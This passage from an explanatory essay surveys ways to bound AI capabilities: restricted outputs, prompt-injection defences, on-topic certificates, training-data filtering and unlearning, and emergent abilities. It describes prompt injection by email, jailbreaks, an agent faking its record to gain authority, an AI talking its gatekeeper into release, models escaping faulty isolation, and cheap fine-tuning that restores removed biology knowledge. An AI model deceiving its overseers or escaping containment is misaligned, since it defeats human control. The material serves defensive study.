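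For the bound to hold, the designer has to count everything the accomplice can observe. If the model can decline to answer, a refusal counts as another possible answer. Differences in response time can also carry information, so the software should return every answer after the same delay.

Limiting how much information a model can output doesn't limit the damage it can do, because one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent loan. The greater benefit of a short list of options is that an engineer can work out what would happen if the model chose each one at the worst possible moment. In the shop, the worst case might be that an urgent complaint goes to the wrong department. The engineer can then estimate how bad each mistake would be without knowing what else the model can do.

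### Answers that follow a grammar

When a task needs more possible answers than anyone could list, a designer can write a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted strings. After each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a permitted string and blocks the others.

Suppose the shop's system can output only refund records, each with an eight-digit order number, one of six reasons and a whole number of dollars from 0 to 500. There are 10⁸ × 6 × 501, or about 3 × 10¹¹, possible records, so each conveys at most about 38 bits. Nobody could read them all, but the worst case is still obvious because no refund can exceed $500.

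A grammar controls the form of an answer better than its meaning. If the shop adds a 100-token comment field to the record, the model can write almost anything in it. A Python grammar guarantees that the output is valid Python, but malware can also be valid Python. So a grammar is a strong limit only if people know the worst that any permitted string could do.

### Permissions outside the model

An assistant that handles email has to read and write free text, but its designer can still limit what it does. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, an attacker might send an email with instructions to forward the owner's bank statements. The model receives the owner's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if they were the owner's.

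*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) proposes a defence that doesn't rely on the model noticing malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The paper presents FIDES, a planner, which is the part of an agent that decides what to do next. FIDES tracks who may see each piece of data (its confidentiality label) and whether it comes from a trusted source (its integrity label). Anything the agent produces using untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. Ordinary software checks the labels against a security policy and blocks any action the policy forbids.

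Suppose the policy forbids payments that depend on untrusted text, and a stranger sends an email asking the assistant to pay an invoice. Even if the email fools the model, the labels show that the payment request came from the email, and the software blocks the payment. The software enforces the policy with fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was.

However, once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it outputs afterwards may count as untrusted, and a strict policy would then block most useful actions. Costa and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding selected information from the planner. For example, software could store the email and give the planner only a reference to it, so that the planner can file the email without reading it. They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring how well agents resist prompt injection, and found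 that it broadened the range of tasks an agent could do securely. Some tasks will remain out of reach, such as following whatever instructions are in the latest email, because the action has to depend on untrusted text.

This kind of guarantee covers only the actions the policy mentions, and only if the labels are right. If a criminal takes over a trusted colleague's account, the labels will be wrong. The policy also does little about bad advice the assistant gives its owner, who may act on it.

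Designers may also want an agent to earn wider permissions by doing good work. This is risky because the agent may be able to fake evidence of its competence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that the owner set a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority when first granting permission. The agent's authority can then rise and fall with its record but never exceed that ceiling. Suppose the shop lets an agent approve refunds of up to $20 at first and up to $200 once it has proved itself. Even if the agent fakes its entire record, it can't approve a refund above $200, a limit the shop accepted from the start.

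According to the same paper, an agent's authority tends to drift up to the ceiling, Lₘₐₓ, and stay there, because it is easiest for the software to keep proposing the last level it justified. Expiring permissions don't lower the worst case, since the agent can earn them again. The shop should therefore choose a ceiling it could accept every day. It also needs a cap on total refunds, because 1,000 refunds of $200 would cost it $200,000.

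### A certificate for staying on topic

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that, unlike these, limits the content of a chatbot's free-text answers. In its hypothetical example, a health service's chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd symbols to the request, then supplies a five-point plan. The method is meant to put a mathematical limit on such off-topic answers that holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet.

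Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable general model. G, the guide, is a much smaller model that the developer trains from scratch on text from the permitted topic only. When a user sends a prompt x, the system works as follows:

1. L proposes an answer y that is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide would produce the same text. The guide never sees the prompt.
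3. The software releases the answer if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), where k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise L proposes another answer. After T rejected answers, the system replies "Abstained".

Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt, the probability that the system outputs a particular answer y is at most

2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

The bound holds because the system can output y on a single try only if L proposes it and the software accepts it. L proposes y with probability L(y|x), and the software accepts it only if that probability is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). The probability of producing y in one try therefore can't exceed 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), and in T tries it can't exceed T times that. The bound doesn't depend on x, so an attacker can't change it by rewording the prompt.

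Suppose a forbidden sentence has ten tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) = 10⁻²⁰. Since 2²⁰ is about 10⁶, the system outputs this sentence with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁴. If L on its own gives each token a probability of 0.1 for a given prompt, it would produce the sentence with probability 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 10,000 times the system's bound. An attacker who asked L to repeat the sentence word for word might raise that probability close to 1, but the bound for the whole system would still be about 10⁻¹⁴.

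Now take an on-topic sentence to which L again assigns a probability of 0.1 per token and the guide assigns 0.05. With k = 2, the software accepts an answer if L's probability per token is, on average, at most four times the guide's. The ratio for this sentence is two, so the software accepts it. It would have rejected the forbidden sentence, whose ratio was ten.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on three topics:

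| Permitted topic | General model | Size of the guide | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible text and other collections |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109.3 million parameters | Articles on other subjects and the same collections |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

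They first chose k so that the software would wrongly reject 10% of on-topic samples. For all three topics, the bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples. In the medical test, the bound for 99% of the off-topic answers was at least six orders of magnitude lower than the probability that L assigned them in reply to an ordinary prompt. The median difference was about 24 orders of magnitude, and it was larger for the other two topics.

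The method also made the system less useful in the medical test. Without restrictions, L scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if L chose the right answer and the software would also accept the correct written answer. With a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic answer in their test set, the score fell to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%, about a third below the unrestricted score.

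### Many wordings of one forbidden answer

The certificate's main weakness is that it bounds the probability of each exact string of tokens, while someone who wants advice on tax fraud will accept it in any wording. Suppose a 100-token plan has 50 places where either of two words would do. The plan then has 2⁵⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁵. If the bound on each is 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 10⁵. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, this total doesn't limit the chance that the model will produce some version of the plan.

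Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound the total probability of all forbidden answers, because there are far too many and nobody can describe the set precisely. They report the highest bound in a finite sample of off-topic answers instead. Their formula does show what a complete guarantee would require. Adding it up over every forbidden answer of N tokens gives a total of at most

2ᵏᴺ · T · G(F),

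where G(F) is the probability that the guide produces any of those answers. With N = 10, k = 2 and T = 1, this is a real limit only if G(F) is below about one in a million. With N = 100, G(F) would have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁰, and nobody knows how to show that for a neural network that writes free text.

The paper overlooks this in one of its examples, a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year from a given set. It recommends a bound of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 3 × 10⁸ a year, so the company should expect any one forbidden response less than once a year. But the bound applies to each response separately, so if the set contains 1,000 responses, the certificate allows about 300 a year in total.

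The guide also gives an answer the same probability whatever the question is. In another of their examples, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but terrible advice on how often to shower. To address this, they suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could stay on topic and still give dangerous advice.

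Even so, the limit is proved for a system that accepts any text and contains a general-purpose model, and the proof doesn't require a list of the model's capabilities. The limit doesn't conflict with the theorem about filters weaker than the model, because it applies to individual strings and doesn't depend on recognising harm.

### Whether a useful system can be contained

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, think restrictions of this kind can't make it both useful and safe. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they accept that burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete would stop it from affecting the world, but then nobody could use it to cure cancer. They argue that any channel that lets it do something useful also lets it do things people don't want.

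They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to build new technology with its help. Alice would have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so she would in effect become the AI's arms and legs. Yudkowsky adds that he once played the AI in a private chat and persuaded the person playing the gatekeeper to let him out, even though doing so lost that person $20. One role-play is weak evidence about machines, but the argument about Alice doesn't depend on it, because she couldn't check what she was building even if nobody could manipulate her.

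This argument is strong for inventions that nobody understands but much weaker as a general claim, because some useful outputs have effects that people can limit in advance. The refund system affects the world only by paying out up to $500 at a time. A mathematical proof in a formal language can be very valuable, and a simple program can check it without anyone having to trust the model that wrote it. Designs for new medicines or machines are harder to contain because no comparable program can check everything they might do.

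Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers won't accept tight restrictions. Companies connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because these features make money. This is a good reason to doubt that the most capable models will be bounded, although it doesn't show that bounding them is impossible.

Restrictions can also fail because people build them badly. In tests during 2026, AI models reached outside systems because their isolation was faulty. Engineers can inspect the software that enforces a restriction, which they can't do in the same way with a model's weights. But a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in that software, so a limit on effects may become less secure as models improve.

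### What restriction costs

How much usefulness a restriction removes depends on how much of the model's breadth the user needed. A shop loses little if its chatbot can't discuss virology. A company that sells a general assistant would lose much of its product if it limited the assistant to one subject. It also can't write a grammar for the assistant's output that permits every harmless answer and no harmful one.

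A developer could instead limit how much detail the model gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A question about igniting fireworks, for instance, may come from someone planning a display or someone planning an attack, and both may need the same information. If the model can only answer or refuse, the developer has to choose between blocking a whole subject, such as virology, and risking dangerous answers. Safe-completion training teaches the model to give only the harmless part, perhaps a general explanation without working instructions.

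The paper reports better safety on dual-use prompts and comparable safety on openly malicious ones. This gives the method fewer drawbacks than a blanket refusal, but it is a much weaker limit than a fixed list. The model has learned to leave out the dangerous details, and only testing can show how reliably it does so.

In *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026), Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu identify a limit on any safeguard that has to judge requests in advance. When an answer would help both a professional and an attacker, the safeguard must decide whether to release it before anyone knows how the requester will use it, and the attacker can copy the professional's wording and conversation history.

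Suppose the safeguard gives useful answers to 90% of genuine researchers. An attacker who imitates one of them perfectly has the same chance of getting an answer, because the safeguard has no information that distinguishes the two. Making the safeguard more intelligent doesn't change this, and the developer can reduce the attacker's chance only by refusing more researchers as well. Wu, Zhu and colleagues derive the exact minimum help that attackers can get in the worst case, and conclude that a system can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access.

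The proposed remedy is a credential that is hard to copy and predicts how people will use the answers. Proof that someone works at a research institute might be one. If only 5% of attackers could obtain it, and the system gave answers to 90% of the people who had it, an attacker's chance of getting an answer would fall from 90% to 4.5%. The chance would not reach zero unless the credential kept out every attacker, including dishonest employees and people who steal an account.

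This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that one often can't tell from the text of a request whether answering it is safe. It also limits what a developer can achieve by improving the system around a model. A hospital can check who its staff are before it lets them ask about dangerous pathogens, but the developer of a public chatbot with anonymous users can't check who is asking. That developer must withhold some useful answers, accept that some attackers will get them, or find a way to build a model without the dangerous knowledge.

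## The case for removing a capability from the model

A language model learns what it knows from its training text, so a developer might keep it ignorant of one subject by controlling that text. On this view, the model could still translate letters, debug code and explain tax forms while lacking the ability its developer chose to leave out. Similarly, a well-read lawyer who has never studied virology can't explain how to grow a virus, however cleverly someone asks. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases language models, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request.

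### Refusing, forgetting and never having learned

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with dangerous viruses can train it to refuse, remove its knowledge of the subject after training, or leave the subject out of its training data.

Refusal training shows the model examples of requests to decline, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the network, so a jailbreak can bring it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often puts a suppressive "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. Refusal can therefore support a limit on what the model does in ordinary use, but not on what it is able to do.

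Researchers call the methods for making a trained model forget "unlearning". One of them, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alters the network so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random list of numbers, while other text produces much the same activations as before. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for unwanted text in a direction unrelated to the original one. The treated models do badly on tests of the subject, but the effect rarely lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's article, reports that fine-tuning can undo the existing methods in several hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) or fewer. In the paper's tests, circuit breaking stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles didn't teach the model about biological weapons, so the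 knowledge that came back must still have been in the network.

The best support for an upper bound on what a model can do is that it never learned the subject, because no prompt can draw out a fact that isn't there. A record of what the training text left out also helps people generalize from the few prompts they have tested to all the others. Suppose this record lowers the probability that the model has a capability from 20% to 2% before any testing. If the tests would miss the capability half the time, finding nothing leaves a probability of about 1%, compared with about 11% without the record.

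### A model trained without weapons-related biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to weapons, such as modifying viruses.

Their filter has a strong and a weak version, both based on a list of about 6,000 terms that a language model extracted from papers on these subjects. The strong version discards every document that contains at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak version does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones, so only about 5% are removed. Filtering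 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Weapons-related biology, without seeing the options together | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The filtered models lost almost nothing on the general tests. Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test, and the filtered models did about that well on the one that didn't let them compare the answer options. They did better on the multiple-choice test, where the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points and the weakly filtered one by nine, so weak filtering removed only half of the advantage. Some of what remained may have come from knowledge of general biology, which can help a model rule out wrong options.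 The unfiltered model wasn't very good at the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a much more capable model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers from the field. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. A model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after a little fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores.

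The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, it would cost about $100, so the computing cost would stop almost nobody. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting good text, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. They add that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling truly dangerous text relates to what a model would learn from it.

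In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, since further training did raise the scores. EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists tampering, and doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited good data.

Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt was much easier than fine-tuning. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the field. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract to answer, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful prompt together.

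### Finer filters and removable parts

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A developer who can only delete whole documents must discard a lot of useful text to remove such phrases. Rathi and Radford instead used a small classifier to find individual tokens about medicine, their harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and hid those tokens during training.

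The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents rather than parts of them raised that figure to about one 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one answered a health question by saying that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". The models showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

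The factor of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the one with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. Filtering left a wider gap in larger models, but they needed a smaller share of their original training computation to close it.

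Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined what a model learned about an unwanted subject to a part of the network that they could delete. During training, text labelled as biology could change only a small set of parameters, which they later set to zero. The main advantage is that what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject tends to end up in the same parameters. In a test with a small English and Spanish model, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the rest of the network only as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary model, a leak of less than 1%.

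The researchers also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model then needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's knowledge of the subject. An attacker would therefore need about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model was trained on, which was about 137 million tokens. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing and not just suppressed.

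Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. Ordinary training changes the weights to make the training text more likely. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text and then, once every 50 steps, used some of it to change the weights in the opposite direction. Both they and Shilov and colleagues measured how much text on the removed subject a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

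| Experiment | After RMU | After filtering | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | 0.15 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, an attacker needed about 20 times as much text as with filtering alone, two million tokens rather than a hundred thousand, but both amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of one novel, and two million is about 20. Part of the difference between the experiments probably comes from the choice of text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, and they tested it on papers from PubMed, a medical database. An attacker who trains the model on PubMed papers gains something just by getting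 it used to how they are written. The ratios between methods are therefore more informative than the token counts, and nobody can yet give a general figure for how much text it takes to fill a gap in a model's knowledge.

### Skills that share parts or build on one another

A developer who already has a broad model might prefer to cut it down rather than train a new one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied two reasons this is difficult.

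One reason to remove a capability from a trained model, rather than train a model without it, is that learning one skill may depend on learning others. In one experiment, researchers gave small networks strings of 64 zeros and ones, along with a few extra digits that specified the problem. In each of four simple problems, the network had to say whether the number of ones in a different set of four positions was odd or even. A fifth problem asked the same about all 16 positions. Of 40 networks trained on all five problems, 27 learned the fifth, but none of the 40 trained on the fifth alone had learned it after two billion examples.

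The fifth problem is hard to learn directly because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 positions does no better than guessing, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four simple problems only needs to combine their answers to solve the fifth.

If real skills build on one another like this, removing an unwanted skill may also prevent a model from learning a useful one that depends on it. If instead a dangerous skill depends on useful ones, the developer can withhold only the last step, which a model that has the others could probably learn quickly. Michaud and colleagues admit that their task is contrived and that specialised training often works. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a large body of general text.

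The other difficulty is that skills may share parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of problems, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one skill. With a little further training, they could often recover some of the skill they had tried to remove. How much came back depended on the random numbers used to start training. When they first trained the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that shrank unneeded connections, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill.

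Michaud and colleagues also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. After some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of parts for Python. They didn't test what else their smaller language models could do, so the experiment doesn't show that these models had lost their other abilities.

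*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports similar trouble with a trained model made of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can delete. The paper's additions to Shilov and colleagues' approach lowered a measure of the hazardous knowledge left in the original experts only from 68.4% to 64.3%.

### Working out what the text left out

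A model may be able to infer a fact that appears in no training document. Suppose no document gives a laboratory's location, but several give its distance from different cities. Anyone who combines the distances can find it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning models on five sets of examples that only implied a piece of information. The models could state the information and use it in new tasks without reasoning in writing, and GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this to models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

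This is a problem for filtering, and it will probably grow as models get better at reasoning. But Treutlein and colleagues left realistic, safety-relevant tasks to later work. Working out one hidden fact is also much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method with dozens of steps, some of which people discovered only by trial and error. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on plenty of general biology and still did no better than chance on the harder version of the test.

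Retrieval is a more immediate problem, since a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. A capability limit doesn't cover prompts that already contain the answer, but a person who wants a weapon can use the answer either way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could use the search tool without the model, so the model may add little. That is true of a fact anyone can read off a page, but less so of a difficult paper that a novice needs explained.

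A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict what the search tool finds. EleutherAI sees this as an advantage, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. But if the company publishes the weights, it can't control what people put in the prompt or how they retrain the model.

### When anyone can change the weights

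Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, an essay for the research company Answer.AI, argues that nobody can guarantee that a released model won't cause harm, because other people can change its weights. He was objecting to a Californian bill that, by his account, required developers to declare, under penalty of perjury, that a model would have no hazardous capability even if someone changed up to 25% of its weights. He compares this to making a manufacturer promise that its microwave ovens will be harmless after customers modify them.

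Howard's claim is literally true, since someone who can change every weight can replace the model with a different one. But an attacker who does this gains nothing from the release, so it is more useful to ask how much work the released model saves. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, an attacker would not have to teach the model English, but would still have to teach it most of the biology.

Howard adds that changing fewer than 0.1% of a model's weights can completely change how it behaves. This is a strong argument against relying on refusal or unlearning, because both leave the knowledge in the model, where a small change can make it accessible again. The argument is weaker against filtering, because an attacker who lacks the missing facts can't add them by adjusting the weights. That is why fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden but did not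 restore it in the filtered models.

An attacker who does have the text is in a much better position. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how this happened with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose training data left out certain viral genomes. Other researchers fine-tuned it on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Developers who release a model's weights can therefore offer only a conditional bound: the model can't give this help unless someone first trains it on enough suitable text. How reassuring that is depends on how hard the text is to get. A state laboratory may already have it, while a novice may not know which papers to look for.

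### Which abilities a developer can leave out

Filtering is most promising for knowledge that is precise, appears in few documents and isn't needed for the tasks people want the model to do. A method for making a particular virus more infectious fits this description. A model doesn't need it to give tax advice, for example, and is unlikely to work it out from general biology. If the developer doesn't release the weights, controls the search tool and finds that the filtered model fails thorough tests, it can reasonably set an upper bound on how much the model could help someone with that method.

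The break-in at the payroll server is a much worse candidate for removal. A model that could do it would need to read code, understand networks and notice other people's mistakes, and a programmer repairing the server wants the same skills from it. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, but a model that is good at finding bugs might rediscover them. Michaud and colleagues raise a deeper version of this problem. If a model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to make capable models with only some of them. If it comes mostly from one general method of reasoning, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

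Filtering also seems to work poorly on general tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suggest that a model can learn a tendency from almost any text because the tendency doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas it learns scientific facts from a small share of the documents.

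Even to remove facts, a developer has to choose the subject before training starts, so they can't filter out the text behind an ability they didn't expect the model to have.

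## Whether breadth makes abilities harder to predict

Researchers disagree about how often developers will find abilities they didn't expect. Some argue that a model with many abilities will often surprise them. Others argue that a general-purpose model's abilities improve together, so developers can measure a few and predict the rest.

Breadth can increase the number of surprises without making any particular ability harder to predict. Suppose a new model might have any of 1,000 abilities, and forecasters have a 1% chance of being wrong about each. They should expect about ten surprises, and if the errors are independent, a model with no surprises would be extremely rare. But the chance of a surprise about one named ability, such as breaking into a payroll server, is still 1%, and breadth makes that ability harder to predict only if it raises that chance.

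### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Developers can predict a model's loss quite accurately. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Average loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and computation.

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that single abilities can change much more abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

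They compare this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for one day than for a season. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed 137 examples, according to a review by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

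These models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about what the jumps mean. The addition figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy may have risen gradually over that range.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

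| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

Steady improvement in the number of correct digits looks like almost no ability followed by a rapid rise if a tester counts only perfect answers. Longer answers make the rise sharper. For a task with 50 steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of complete success from 0.5% to 61%.

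Small tests exaggerate the effect. If a model answers one question in 1,000 correctly, it has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and it will then seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens instead of counting only perfect answers. When they asked more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those two rules anyway. But the jumps also disappeared when they rescored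 some of the tasks for LaMDA, a family of Google models, using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

This explains many jumps well, but they can still be dangerous. Someone who wants to break into a server needs a program that works, and one with 90% of its steps right may be useless, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure in that case. The explanation is useful because a tester who scores each step separately may see an ability coming while the rate of complete success is still close to zero.

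Turning those scores into a forecast is difficult because small errors in the estimate for each step compound over many steps. If a tester predicts that the next model will get each of 50 steps right with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the predicted chance of getting them all right is anywhere between 0.03% and 8%. That calculation also assumes the steps are independent, which they may not be, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge for the digits in a sum. A model that has learned to carry digits will tend to get several of them right together.

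### The jumps that remain

Partial credit can hide a failure as well as reveal progress. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it scores well, although it is off by 7,000. They also point out that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed jumps in performance even with partial credit. They describe an experiment in which Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps on two knowledge tests when using the Brier score.

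*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and one wrong answer 0.8%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the right answer four times the probability that the small model did.

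They measured this effect in five families of models. On one science test, the log probability of the right answer was closely correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the listed wrong ones, the correlation was that close for only 40%. Switching to the Brier score, the first paper's remedy, didn't restore the lost predictability here.

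Chance during training can also make an ability appear to jump as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of their data. The researchers tested the models on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't. The probability of learning it rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

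The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split. They found a similar split after partly resetting a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and retraining it 80 times on a mixture that included MMLU questions. Many models in the better group scored no higher than guessing, though, so the experiment mostly shows that some models learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer and others didn't. Nobody has repeated such experiments hundreds of times with a model of commercial size. If the pattern holds there, a company that trains its largest model once could estimate the model's chance of acquiring an ability but couldn't be sure of the outcome.

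Jumps are much harder to see across large groups of models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. Individual models could still change suddenly, since an average over thousands of them would smooth out jumps that occur at different model sizes.

### How researchers find a common factor

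The case for predictability starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a single number can summarise much of the table. Psychologists have looked for such a number in human test scores since 1904. One method, called principal component analysis, has four steps:

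1. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and it gives each model one overall score.
4. Divide the variance of that sum by the total variance of all the columns. The result is the share of the variation that the component explains.

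If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share of

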